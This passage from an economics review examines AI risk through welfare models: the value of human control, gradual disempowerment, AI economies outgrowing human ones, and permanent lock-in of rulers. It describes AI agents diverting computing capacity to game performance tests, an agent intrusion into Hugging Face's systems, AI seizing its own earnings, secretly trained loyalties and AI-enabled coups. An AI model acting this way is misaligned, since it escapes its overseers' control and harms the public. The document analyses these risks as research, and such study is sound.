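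AI compares less favorably over a whole future, because consumption also grows without it. In Jones's single gamble, growth of 10% instead of 2% adds about 17 points of lifetime welfare, while a permanent loss of control subtracts κ/0.02, or 50κ. The gain and the loss are equal when κ is about one third, the same as the welfare lost from a 25% cut in today's consumption. Above that, the planner refuses an AI that brings fast growth and takes control, even if it could never kill anybody. Longer lives matter more than growth here too. If AI also halves mortality, the planner accepts it for κ up to about 2, but a κ of 1 still lowers the extinction risk the planner will tolerate from 29% to 17%.

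On this scale, Growiec and Prettner's treatment of people without power amounts to a κ of 6 at today's consumption if the AI's goals are bad and a κ of 0 if they are good.

Choosing a value for a is hard. Setting it to 1 today is convenient, but people who live under a dictator or spend their days following a manager's orders have less control than others. AI could raise a for workers by freeing them from their jobs. A single number also combines private choices, such as where to live, with a share in governing, and people could keep the first but lose the second.

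### Evidence that people pay to decide for themselves

The economist Amartya Sen gave the best-known argument that consumption is the wrong measure of welfare. His capability approach judges a life by what a person is able to do and be. A person who is fasting may eat as little as a person who is starving, so a measure based on food intake treats them alike, even though only the first could have eaten more.

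Separate research examines procedural utility, the value people get from how a decision is made, apart from its result. Entrepreneurs and scientists, for example, seem to give up income for independence. This evidence is only suggestive, since people may also start businesses because they overestimate their chances of success.

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2013; final version in *Econometrica*, 2014), Bartling, Fehr and Herz measured the value of control in a laboratory. They paired volunteers as a principal, who starts with the right to run a project, and an agent, who runs it if the principal hands over that right. Whoever runs the project chooses between two versions of it, and the two players may prefer different ones. That person also chooses and pays for an effort level, which sets the percentage chance of success.

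The experimenters asked each principal for the lowest effort by the agent at which she would hand the project over. At that effort, she should be indifferent between keeping the project and handing it over, and each option amounts to a lottery with known chances and payoffs. Later, the principals put a cash value on both lotteries, which the experimenters described without mentioning the project or the agent.

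A principal who cared only about the payoffs would value the two lotteries equally. On average, the principals valued the lottery from delegating 16.7% more than the one from keeping control. They had been willing to delegate only to an agent who would do distinctly better for them than they could do for themselves, and the difference in value is what they gave up to stay in charge.

Most subjects paid a premium in ten versions of the game with different payoffs, and the same people tended to pay more each time. The premium rose with the stakes and when the agent's interests were closer to the principal's. The second result is surprising, because a like-minded agent is safer to trust. If people felt the same about AI, an AI ruler with the right goals would not make up for the loss of control, contrary to what Growiec and Prettner's cornucopia scenario assumes.

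In *Freedom, Power and Interference*, Neri and Rommeswinkel tested why people value the right to make a choice. Players in their experiment bid for a right that could let them affect their own result (freedom), affect somebody else's (power), or stop somebody else from affecting theirs (non-interference). Neri and Rommeswinkel found no evidence that people value power, and stronger evidence that they value non-interference than that they value freedom. They take this to mean that people care less about holding a decision right than about nobody else holding it.

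This complicates the agency term. People may resent a ruler's decision but accept the same result from the weather, and it isn't obvious whether an AI that ran the economy would be more like the ruler or the weather. Neither experiment involved machines, and both concern one person's decisions, whereas a voter among millions has almost no influence on the result and many other people interfere with it. The laboratory premium is therefore weak evidence of what people would pay for humanity to go on governing itself.

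*Choose Your Agent* (2026) gave people a choice of AI help in negotiations. It reports that many preferred an adviser to a delegate that would negotiate for them, even though this cost them money. They often said they wanted to stay in control, while those who preferred the delegate wanted to save effort. Some of the reluctance to delegate came from distrust of bots, which, unlike a wish for control, should fade if the bots prove reliable.

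*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), which surveys attitudes to AI agents, adds the loss of what it calls the experiential value of human involvement. People get something from learning, making things or talking to a friend that they lose if an AI does it for them, however good the result. They could lose this without any takeover, even if they kept every legal right.

### Putting a price on control

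An economist can fairly reply that none of this requires a new measure. A modeler can subtract from people's consumption the extra amount they would accept in return for giving up control, and leave the formula unchanged. The agency term does much the same thing, since it converts control into the units of Jones's scale.

The result then depends heavily on how the harm from losing control changes as people get richer. Losing control may always lower utility by the same amount, as in the formula above. Or it may always be equivalent to losing the same share of consumption, so that a person without control gets as much from $117,000 as a free person gets from $100,000. These two assumptions can imply exactly the same harm today but completely different harms in a rich future. In this table, AI either kills everyone or brings 10% growth and a total, permanent loss of control, with γ = 2 and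 no health gains.

| Extra consumption that would make up for lost control today | κ | Highest tolerable extinction risk if the utility loss is fixed | If the loss is a fixed share of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 16.7% (the laboratory premium) | 0.14 | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0% | 3.7% |
| 100% | 0.50 | Refuses the AI at any risk | 2.5% |
| 200% | 0.67 | Refuses the AI at any risk | 0% |

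Extrapolating a premium from the laboratory to a whole lifetime is highly speculative, but even this small premium cuts the tolerable risk by almost half if the utility loss is fixed. If the loss is a share of consumption, explosive growth soon makes it trivial, because a person whose utility is near its ceiling loses little utility when her consumption falls by a seventh.

The experiments can't show which version is right. Bartling and colleagues found that the premium rises with the stakes of the decision, but the people deciding were no richer when the stakes were higher. Jones's treatment of life favors the fixed loss, since the price of a year of life in his model rises as people get richer. It would be odd if control were the only thing money can't make that lost value relative to life.

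More consumption can add at most 1/c to a person's utility, where c is their consumption as a multiple of today's average. If a total loss of control lowers utility by a fixed amount κ, no amount of money makes up for it once κ is larger than 1/c. With the laboratory's κ of 0.14, that happens at seven times today's average consumption, or about $280,000 a year. Poorer people are easier to compensate. With a κ of 1, a planner acting for average Americans turns down 10% growth without control, but a planner acting for people who live on a quarter as much accepts it, and would refuse only if κ were above 1.33.

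### Rights that money cannot replace

Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, examines how the second welfare theorem changes when money cannot make up for some losses. The standard theorem says that, under certain conditions, a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and then letting markets work. Perrier's version gives each person preferences over combinations of goods and autonomy rights. A right is non-fungible if, after it changes, no change in a person's goods could leave her exactly as well off as before. Cash transfers cannot replace such a right, so society has to assign and protect it directly.

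The agency term produces a weaker form of this. Under it, a total loss of control may be impossible to compensate for, but a small loss can still be compensated for. Perrier's definition covers changes of any size. Much of Perrier's paper concerns a different problem, AI systems whose own preferences shift with context, and it doesn't estimate how many human rights are non-fungible.

Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, proposes replacing the measure altogether. Ruan thinks that once artificial general intelligence (AGI) makes production cheap, output will be a poor guide to how well people live. Ruan's Flourishing Value Theory defines value as what an action adds to people's lasting ability to flourish, compared with what would have happened otherwise. It covers health, relationships, meaning and the environment as well as money. It also treats agency as part of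 value, which requires that people have real options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, are free to change their goals, and have a say in the systems that shape their choices.

Ruan calls models like Jones's indispensable but argues that we learn little about what a good life after AGI would contain from an objective that includes only consumption, total utility or survival. Ruan's theory also lets gains in one area offset losses in another only above certain minimum levels, so more entertainment can't make up for the destruction of a community's autonomy.

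A planner can't use this yet. Ruan offers no equations, arguing that people should settle the value judgments before anyone writes formulas that might hide them. That is sensible, but floors are hard to apply once there is risk. If any chance of falling below the floor rules out a choice, the planner must reject both AI and the status quo, because dictators can take power without AI. If some chance is acceptable, someone has to decide how much and for what gain, which serves the same purpose as choosing κ.

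### Why contentment afterwards is a poor test

A planner who judges a takeover by how satisfied people are afterwards will approve one that people adapt to, whatever they thought of it beforehand. Suppose κ is 1 today and falls to 0 as people get used to having no control. Infinite wealth without control then scores 6 by their current values and 7 by their later ones.

Sen raised this problem about poverty. People with few prospects often come to want only what they can get, so a survey of their satisfaction makes their lives look better than they are. Economists call such wants adaptive preferences, and AI makes them more troublesome because the system that serves people's wants may also shape them. Ruan points out that such a system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create. Perrier formalizes this as a manipulation externality. The harm from factory smoke can be measured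 by how much a neighbor minds it, but manipulation changes the preferences needed to measure its harm.

Some early evidence comes from chatbots. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where several of them work. They looked for conversations that could lead a user to false beliefs, to value judgments that weren't really her own, or to actions that went against her values. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

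In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues suggest that what users like in the short term may reduce their control over their own lives in the long run, but their data can't rule out that people have a lasting wish to defer. In the main set of conversations, some users who had sent messages drafted by the AI later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Chat transcripts rarely show what a person did next, so the study mostly measured the potential for harm.

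Adaptation isn't always a mistake. The elderly hospital patients who valued their lives more highly than outsiders expected had learned from their illness what living with it was like, and nobody had arranged for them to be content. Perrier similarly treats a change of preferences as benign if it comes from a person's own learning or from public information. Satisfaction is better evidence when people know how they came to feel as they do, can compare their lives with others, and could still go back. A population under permanent AI rule might be satisfied without meeting any of these conditions.

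### The well-kept population

Many people willingly hand over decisions, and most of them are right to. Sharma and colleagues don't count it as disempowerment when someone forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS, or when an adult chooses to defer to someone else. If people choose convenience over control every day, a high κ seems to reflect the values of philosophers rather than those of ordinary consumers.

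Nearly all of this evidence concerns delegation that people can reverse. Someone who lets an AI book her holidays can cancel the service. Her choice shows that she values temporary control over her holidays less than the time it takes, but it is almost no evidence of how bad it would be for her to lose control of everything permanently. The laboratory premium points the other way but has the same weakness, because the principals gave up control of one project at a time, and only for the length of the experiment.

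Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We’re Not Talking About* treats comfortable dependence as a likelier danger than extinction, and compares it to the way people turned wolves into dogs. The article grants that dependence is partly subjective, since a parent may feel he is learning during hours of scrolling that his children see as neglect. Someone could accept the comparison and draw the opposite conclusion, because a dog with a kind owner probably has an easier life than a wolf.

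Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) makes a much better case for such a life. He imagines a world where machines do every useful job better than people, and asks what could still make human life worth living. He thinks pleasure, rich experience and activities done for their own sake could all survive, and that people could give themselves artificial purposes, as players do in a game. But he assumes this world is well governed and has already solved its political problems, so the book is good evidence that people could live well without useful work, but weaker evidence that they could do so without any power to correct those who look after them.

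A defender of the consumption-only score has to assume that κ is close to zero, that growth will outweigh the loss, or that the judgment of people who have adapted should outweigh ours. To reject the score, a critic has to assume that our judgment today should still count even if people later are content. That assumption is open to doubt, since a devout villager in 1700 might have thought our lives disastrously empty, and hardly anyone now believes she should have been able to veto them. The critic can answer that the generations in between could see what they were giving up and sometimes changed course, which people without control could not do.

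## Economies that grow while people lose control of them

People could lose control of their society without a takeover or a disaster, even if every AI did what its operator asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today largely because they can't run without people. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, shop or strike, but they also have some influence because the systems need them to work, pay taxes and obey the law. If AI removes that need, deliberate influence weakens too, since a strike achieves little when the employer can do without the strikers.

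### When nobody needs human work

A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for money, and she has money because somebody pays for her work. Labor receives about 60% of US output, a share that has hardly moved in a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. So most of the economy is people making things for other people. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other ones. If AI does nearly all cognitive work better and more cheaply, workers will have few other tasks to move to, and most consumers will no longer get their income from wages.

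Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to adopt such AI quickly, because a copy needs only computing power and because a firm that keeps people in charge of every decision will be slower than its rivals. People who see this coming have less reason to train for the work, which makes them even easier to replace.

Governments need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and obey the law day to day, which gives them a reason to educate people and listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on AI profits to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue. A rentier state can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and has less reason to care what anyone else thinks. Norway is a partial counterexample because it stayed democratic after it struck oil, but its government still needs Norwegians to pay taxes and staff the police. Police officers can also refuse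 to fire on a crowd. Automated forces would remove that limit, and better surveillance would help a government stop protests before they start.

The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its believers tended to die out with them. If AI systems write, recommend and pass on much of what people read, an idea could spread even if it does its readers no good. An early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behavior in another company's model. Sydney did little harm, and the case shows only that such behavior can persist partly because machines reproduce it easily.

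Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three systems cannot be relied on to keep each other in check. If a government taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, people would depend on the state for their living just as the state stopped depending on them. A state that protected people from manipulative AI content would gain power over what its citizens read. Companies can also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

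Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Neither has to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that handing decisions to AI systems is not permanent disempowerment as long as people can still replace those systems and have institutions that can revise the arrangement.

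### A shrinking share of a growing economy

Human consumption equals the human share of output multiplied by output. It therefore grows at

growth of output − rate at which the human share shrinks

with both rates compounded continuously. Suppose people consume 60% of output today, output grows by 30% a year and the human share shrinks by 10% a year. After 41 years the share is below 1%. Output has grown about 220,000-fold, however, so human consumption has risen 3,600-fold.

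The table holds output growth at 30% and varies how fast the share shrinks. The last column applies the resulting consumption growth to Jones's single gamble with γ = 2, assuming constant rates and the same population path as in his model.

| Yearly fall in the human share | Growth of human consumption | Years until the share is below 1% | Human consumption by then (today = 1) | Highest extinction risk the planner accepts |
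|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 41 | 3,600 | 5.9% |
| 20% | 10% | 20 | 7.7 | 4.9% |
| 28% | 2% | 15 | 1.3 | 0% |
| 35% | −5% | 12 | 0.56 | Refuses the AI at any risk |

A two-outcome model treats the first two rows as successes. In the first, the planner accepts a higher extinction risk than the 4.9% that Jones calculated for 10% growth, even though people end up with almost no part in the economy. Only a model that counts losing control as a harm, for example through the agency term, would rate this future lower. The second row has the same growth as Jones's good outcome, so his formula scores them the same. In the last row, people's share shrinks faster than output grows, so they get poorer while the economy booms.

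The 30% growth rate is at the high end of published forecasts. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) takes it from Aschenbrenner, who thinks growth could reach this rate by the end of the decade. The paper compares it with scenarios in which growth climbs to 18% by 2045 or reaches only 2.7% or 2.2%. At 2.7% growth, people get poorer if their share shrinks by more than 2.7% a year. The 10% fall in their share is an invented figure, and it has no precedent in the past century, when labor's share was stable.

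No economy can grow by 30% a year for very long on one planet, and the timing of the slowdown matters. Suppose that after 41 years growth drops back to 2% while the human share keeps shrinking by 10% a year, because AI systems outbid people for energy and materials. Human consumption then falls by 8% a year, returning to today's level after another 102 years. After 24 more years it reaches one seventh of that level, where life is no better than death under Jones's formula. Even if nobody is alive after that point, his planner still prefers this future to the status quo and would accept a further 1.3% risk of immediate extinction to get it. At a 2% discount rate, everything after year 168 gets no more than about 3.5% of the weight it would get today.

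The 3,600-fold rise also applies only to things that an economy can make more of. The supply of land doesn't grow, so if people's share of it shrinks as fast as their share of income, they have one sixtieth as much land after 41 years. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which food and housing become unaffordable because AI systems have better-paying uses for land and energy, while entertainment and artificial companionship cost almost nothing. A single average for consumption would not show this difference.

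### A human economy beside an AI economy

Growth models usually assume that people own everything, so when labor's share of income falls, income moves from workers to owners but people still receive all of it. Restrepo (2025) finds that once computing power can do all valuable work, labor's share of income tends to zero and growth in computing power drives output. People would still own the computers, so their share of income would vanish only if AI itself controlled income.

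*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) includes a case in which the economy grows while people lose control of it. In its framework, production needs both physical capital and cognitive work, and neither can replace the other. Transformative AI can do all the cognitive work in place of people and can run on any available hardware, so capital, including chips and robots, becomes the scarce input, and its share of income tends to 100%.

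They then suppose that AI controls its own earnings. Managers might give it that control to keep up with competitors, or it might take control by force. As long as it respects human property, people and AI save and invest side by side. The AI economy grows faster, so its share of all capital also approaches 100%. Growth speeds up, but all of the acceleration goes to AI. Inequality among people may fall again after an initial rise, since the human economy carries on much as before.

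Growiec and colleagues give no growth rates for the two economies, but an example shows how misleading total growth could be. If the human economy grows by 2% a year and the AI economy, starting at 1% of output, grows by 30%, AI produces half of output after 16 years and 99% after 33. By then total output is growing at almost 30% a year, but human consumption has not quite doubled, just as it would have without AI. A modeler who mistook the 30% for growth in everyone's consumption would let the planner accept an extinction risk of 6.3%, when the correct figure is zero because people gain nothing from the AI economy.

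Growiec and colleagues warn that the two economies may conflict over energy, land or minerals. A sufficiently capable AI could then ignore human property rights and set people's income at whatever level it chose, possibly zero. The rest of their paper assumes this doesn't happen.

### AI agents that divert computing capacity

AI could also divert resources from an economy that people own entirely. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms that combine labor with AI services and hand their computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent can use the capacity for useful work or for an unauthorized task, such as gaming a performance test. It values both the firm's expected profit and the test score. The owner knows this but can't control how the agent uses the capacity.

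A loss that destroys part of everyone's income becomes more likely as the agents together divert more capacity. Pinter cites the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems as a reminder that an agent's unauthorized actions can hurt outsiders.

Price changes limit diversion. When agents divert more, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labor makes the remaining useful AI more profitable, so an agent that cares about profit puts more capacity back into useful work. The common risk of disaster has the opposite effect. A disaster would reduce profits but leave the test score intact, so an agent that expects one has less reason to do useful work.

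Together these forces can give the same economy two stable outcomes. In one of Pinter's examples, agents divert about 3% of capacity if they expect little diversion and about 87% if they expect a lot. By his formula, the chance of the common loss is roughly 14% in the first case and 99% in the second. If the loss happens, people lose 99% of their income. Until then, output in the second case is still about two-thirds of what it would be with no diversion.

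Firms also build too much AI in his basic model. Each owner takes wages and the common risk as given, but when they all expand, wages rise and agents divert more. If agents already divert some capacity and the feedback from risk is not too strong, a small coordinated cut in AI capacity raises human welfare. In his numerical example, the best level of capacity is 14% below what firms choose.

In a model with two sectors, the advice can reverse. More AI in the device industry can make software relatively scarce and expensive, which draws the agents in software firms back to useful work. Extra checking by every firm doesn't always help. If less diversion raises wages, useful AI becomes less profitable, which offsets part of the gain. But moving some money from AI capacity to checking can still raise welfare.

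Pinter has no data on how much agents care about test scores, so he asked frontier AI models for plausible parameter values. Their central estimates imply a single outcome with relatively low diversion, but their adverse scenarios imply much larger losses. AI models are an odd source for estimates of AI misbehavior, and Pinter calls the exercise exploratory.

### Output that nobody has checked

Diverted capacity lowers output in Pinter's model. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, worry about failures that raise measured output. They assume that the range of tasks AI can do expands with computing power, whereas people's ability to check the results depends on experience, which people gain by doing the work that AI takes over. Firms use AI without checking it because they keep the savings while others bear much of the damage. The resulting drain on resources is

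leak = (1 − alignment) × (1 − share of work that people can check) × AI labor

where alignment runs from 0 to 1. If alignment is 0.9 and people can check half the work, 5% of AI labor leaks. Examples are software that passes every test but contains a hidden security flaw, and a tutoring program that keeps students happy by giving them the answers.

The leak then competes with people for output, because

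growth of capital = output − human consumption − leak − wear and tear

If the leak grows faster than productivity, measured output can boom while people have less to consume or invest, until hidden failures surface and capital shrinks suddenly. Catalini and colleagues call this a "Hollow Economy". They think better monitoring, practice in simulators and liability rules could prevent it. If people could check 75% of AI's work instead of 50%, the leak would halve, so society could use twice as much AI labor with the same leak as before.

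The model is more useful for identifying what drives the leak than for estimating how large it might be. Its first formula measures misdirected AI labor, and its second subtracts that labor from output as though each unit destroyed exactly one unit of goods.

Catalini and colleagues also ask whether the leak is a loss. Their measure of welfare adds people's utility from consumption to λ (lambda) times AI's utility from the leaked resources. If λ is 0, AI is a tool and the leak is pure waste. If λ is 1, AI is humanity's successor, and human consumption could fall to zero without lowering total welfare, provided AI gained enough. The models of Jones and of Growiec and Prettner count only human utility, which amounts to setting λ to 0.

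Even with a high λ, not all of the leak would count as welfare, since no AI obviously benefits from a hidden security flaw. Counting diverted resources as welfare would require evidence that AI systems have welfare and that those resources improve it. By the same reasoning, a world in which AI had killed everyone could score well if the surviving AI systems lived good lives, so λ affects the value of extinction as much as that of disempowerment.

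### Property, alignment and competition

People who own shares in AI companies can have an income without a job. If people keep owning the capital, their consumption should grow about as fast as output, and the good outcome in a two-outcome model is roughly right on average, however unequally people divide the gains. This is a serious objection to the scenarios in which the human share collapses, because Growiec and colleagues get that result only by assuming that AI keeps its own earnings.

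Property rights last only while somebody enforces them, though, and the enforcers may stop needing the owners. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* expects wealth to matter more, but it also expects AI that replaces labor to weaken society's reasons to care about people. A state could respect every title deed but tax land according to what a data center would pay for it, which few homeowners could afford. In the dual economy, the human share vanishes even though property rights hold. Secure property might keep people as rich as they are now, or make them much richer, but it wouldn't preserve their influence once their share of the economy became negligible.

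Economists may be too ready to assume that institutions such as property rights will last. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* criticizes them for changing the parameters of their models but not the basic structure. An economist who commented on it largely agreed, and added that journals make it much easier to publish small changes to established models. This helps explain why the models leave out loss of control, but it isn't evidence that property rights will fail. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* considers the hopeful possibility that superintelligent AI makes property meaningless by ruling like a benevolent god, but doubts it will happen because AI companies would have to let their systems follow their own moral judgment.

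A second objection is that if AI does what people want, the economy it runs would give them what they want. That depends on whose wishes the AI follows. Pinter cites Korinek and Balwit's distinction between an AI aligned with its operator and one aligned with society. A company's AI can serve the company by lobbying against a tax that would benefit everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems is not enough, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop people's gradual loss of influence.

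They may underrate how much good advisers could help ordinary people. A citizen with a capable and loyal AI could understand a bill or a budget better than most legislators do now, and could find others who share her interests. Even the tobacco industry, after decades of successful lobbying, faced advertising bans and high taxes in most rich countries. But the citizens who won those measures had votes and incomes that the industry couldn't take away, so their success is weaker evidence about a future in which votes and incomes no longer give citizens power.

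Competition is the remaining safeguard, since a firm whose AI wastes resources should lose to one whose AI doesn't. Pinter's price effect formalizes this, but part of the effect works through wages, so that part lasts only while useful AI needs human workers to complement it. Once production no longer needs them, only the ordinary tendency of AI capacity to become more valuable as it becomes scarcer remains. Kulveit and colleagues, however, see competition as the main reason firms will push people out of decisions. Competition also rewards firms for serving whoever has money to spend. With a 1% human share, 99% of output would go to purposes other than human consumption, though 1% of a vastly larger economy could still make people very rich.

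## Values or rulers that cannot be replaced

People who have lost control of their society may win it back, and the harm depends heavily on how long that takes. Until now, countries have sooner or later left bad governments behind, because rulers die, armies change sides, and children grow up with different values from their parents. Extinction is the obvious example of an absorbing state, a condition that is never left once entered. People could also live in one if AI let a ruler or a set of values last forever.

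### Four states, three of them final

Suppose a society is open, meaning that its people can still replace their rulers and revise their values. Each year it has a small chance of moving into one of three absorbing states: locked-in good values, locked-in bad rule, or extinction. If the yearly chances are g, b and x and never change, the society eventually leaves the open state, and the probability that it ends up under bad rule is

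b / (g + b + x)

In a made-up example, a society has a 0.3% chance each year of locking in good values, a 0.2% chance of locking in bad rule and a 0.1% chance of extinction. After about 115 years, there is an even chance that the society is still open, meaning that none of these has happened. In the long run, it has a 50% chance of locked-in good values, a 33% chance of locked-in bad rule and a 17% chance of extinction.

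The expected welfare of the open society is

V = (u_open + (g × u_good + b × u_bad) / r) / (r + g + b + x)

where r is the discount rate and each u is the welfare of one year in that state. Extinction scores zero. On Jones's scale with γ = 2, let a year in the open society score 6, a year under good values 7 and a year under bad rule 3. At a discount rate of 2%, V is then equivalent to a steady 5.7 a year, close to the open society's own score. At 0.1%, it is equivalent to 4.7 a year, close to 4.5, the average of the three final states weighted by their probabilities. An impatient planner mostly cares about the open years, and a patient one about where society ends up.

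Real cases may not be quite this final. The philosopher William MacAskill points out in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that rulers who could change their society, but never will, have locked it in as firmly as if change were impossible. He prefers a definition from *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of society becomes locked in when people's uncertainty about its long-run form drops sharply. The model can allow for less final cases by giving bad rule a small yearly chance of ending.

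### What a regime costs

A regime that takes D points of welfare from people each year, and has a yearly chance λ of ending, costs in total

D / (r + λ)

Losses in later years count for less because the planner discounts them at rate r and because the regime, which ends at rate λ, may be gone by then. (This λ is unrelated to the weight that Catalini and colleagues put on AI welfare.) At a 2% discount rate, the total loss is about 14 times the yearly loss D if the regime has a 5% chance of ending each year, and 50 times D if it is permanent.

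On Jones's scale, a D of 3 is as bad as cutting an average American's consumption to a quarter of its level. Suppose D is 3 and there is a 5% chance that AI brings both 10% growth and such a regime. The highest extinction risk that Jones's planner accepts then falls from 4.9% to 4.3% if the regime has a 5% chance of ending each year, or to 2.7% if it is permanent.

If an ordinary year is worth 6, a permanent regime of this kind is half as bad as extinction at any discount rate, because both losses last for ever and discounting reduces them in the same proportion. It would be worse than extinction if it made lives worse than death. A regime that can end is 14% as bad as extinction at a discount rate of 2%, but only 1% as bad at 0.1%, so a more patient planner would worry less about it relative to extinction.

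A lower discount rate makes permanent tyranny worse relative to extinction if the planner counts the sudden death of everyone alive as a loss in itself, in addition to the future years lost. If that extra loss equals 50 ordinary years, permanent tyranny is 25% as bad as extinction at a 2% discount rate and 48% as bad at 0.1%.

### How long autocracies have lasted

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, identified 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They define a regime by the rules, formal or informal, that decide which group leaders come from and who influences policy. A regime can therefore outlast its leader, as Egypt's did when Hosni Mubarak succeeded Anwar Sadat. Leaders lasted about seven years on average, half as long as regimes. About 13% of military regimes failed each year, compared with about 2% of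 monarchies.

More than half of the regime breakdowns led to another autocracy, though, as in Iran in 1979. If half had led to democracy, the yearly chance of an autocracy ending in democracy would be about 3.5%, not the 7% that the average regime's lifespan implies.

| | Yearly chance of ending | Cost at a 2% discount rate, in years of D | Cost at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military regime | 13% | 7 | 8 |
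| Average autocratic regime | 7% | 11 | 14 |
| Autocracy until democracy replaces it | 3.5% | 18 | 28 |
| Monarchy | 2% | 25 | 48 |
| Permanent regime | 0% | 50 | 1,000 |

These averages mix fragile regimes with sturdy ones, so they understate the expected cost. If half of all regimes have a 12% yearly chance of ending and the other half 2%, the average is 7%. At a 2% discount rate, using that average gives an expected cost of 11 years of D, while calculating the cost for each half separately and then averaging gives 16.

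The rates also depend on what counts as the end of a regime. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) uses a lower threshold and counts 925 regimes in the countries and years where Geddes and colleagues count 487, democracies included. Geddes and colleagues treat Iran under the two Pahlavi shahs, from 1925 to 1979, as one regime. Djuve and colleagues split it in 1941, when British and Soviet forces invaded, and again at the coup of 1953. The right count for D / (r + λ) is one based on when the harm stopped, which neither dataset measures directly.

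The longer record of Djuve and colleagues covers more than 1,900 regimes since 1789, and the rate of breakdown varies widely over that period. Between 1% and 5% of regimes broke down each year from 1880 to the First World War, compared with about 20% in the revolutionary year 1848. Djuve and colleagues write that "All political regimes eventually die", and nothing in their data contradicts this. But a few regimes have lasted a very long time. Tokugawa rule in Japan, which they date from 1615, survived until 1868. A planner with a 2% discount rate would give a tyranny that lasted that long more than 99% of the weight of a permanent one.

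### How AI could close the usual exits

Djuve and colleagues also record how each regime ended. The largest single category is change guided by the rulers themselves, such as turning a monarchy into a republic. Military coups are almost as common, and all types of coup combined are the most common ending. Wars and uprisings account for many of the others. Nearly all of these endings require people to disobey, invade, die or change their minds, and AI could make each of those less likely.

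| How regimes have ended | What AI could change | What could still end the regime |
|---|---|---|
| Coups by officers or insiders | Automated forces have no officers to change sides | Insiders who control the software |
| Uprisings | Cheap surveillance finds organizers early, and machines don't refuse to fire | Citizens with capable AI of their own |
| War or foreign intervention | One power gets so far ahead that it has no rivals | A rival with comparable AI |
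| The ruler's death | Medicine extends the ruler's life, or an AI imitates the ruler | Quarrels among heirs or copies |
| Changes that rulers guide | Rulers fix the goals of their successors, or their own | A ruler who decides to step down |

*AGI and Lock-in* contains the most developed argument that the yearly chance of ending could fall almost to zero. It has four steps.

1. Digital storage with error correction can keep a detailed statement of values, or an AI that understands them, unchanged for as long as somebody maintains the copies.
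2. An AI that has those values as its goal can apply them to new cases. If later versions drift, the institution can reload the original and ask it.
3. Such AIs could run the government, the army and the police, so the institution wouldn't depend on people whose loyalty might change.
4. If the institution has overwhelming economic and military power, or the main powers set it up together, no outsider can overthrow it.

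Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude only that an institution like this could possibly pursue its values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The second step assumes that engineers can reliably give an AI the goals they choose. In the models above, extinction usually happens because they fail to do this. Progress on alignment therefore lowers x, but it also makes it possible for people to lock in values, good or bad.

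In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe a simple way for a regime to keep its supporters loyal: it saves a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keeps replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. The Forethought essay gives the hypothetical example of Stalin in the 1950s with an AI that closely imitated him, so that every member of the Politburo, the police and the army could be a copy. MacAskill also thinks that people who can design the minds of the next generation would design them to approve of the regime. A dictator would then not need surveillance or terror, and opinion polls would show general contentment.

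*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about how a small group could take power. Such coups would raise b, the yearly chance of entering bad rule, whereas *AGI and Lock-in* is mostly about λ, the chance of leaving it.

1. Anyone who wanted to seize power has needed many people to cooperate, and those people could refuse.
2. AI that does the work of soldiers, hackers, planners and officials would remove much of that need.
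3. A small group could gain control of such AI by ordering systems that obey only the head of a government or company, by secretly training loyalty to itself into systems that others will use, or by keeping the most powerful capabilities from everybody else.
4. The group could then stage a military coup, build an armed force of its own, or use an office it already holds to remove legal checks one after another.

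Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI systems to refuse to help with coups, outsiders to test them for hidden loyalties, and several parties to share access to the strongest capabilities. The risk of a coup through the army depends on how far armed forces hand weapons and command to machines, which they can still decide. But automating a small part of the forces could be enough, because past plotters have often succeeded with a few units while everyone else waited to see who would win.

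Some of the tools that could make rulers hard to replace already exist. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems that help governments coerce people, control information or escape accountability. The features that make this possible, such as centralized data and gaps in oversight, appear under both democratic and autocratic governments, and the systems need not be advanced or even very accurate. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state could also become totalitarian without anyone seizing it, if it no longer depended on its people.

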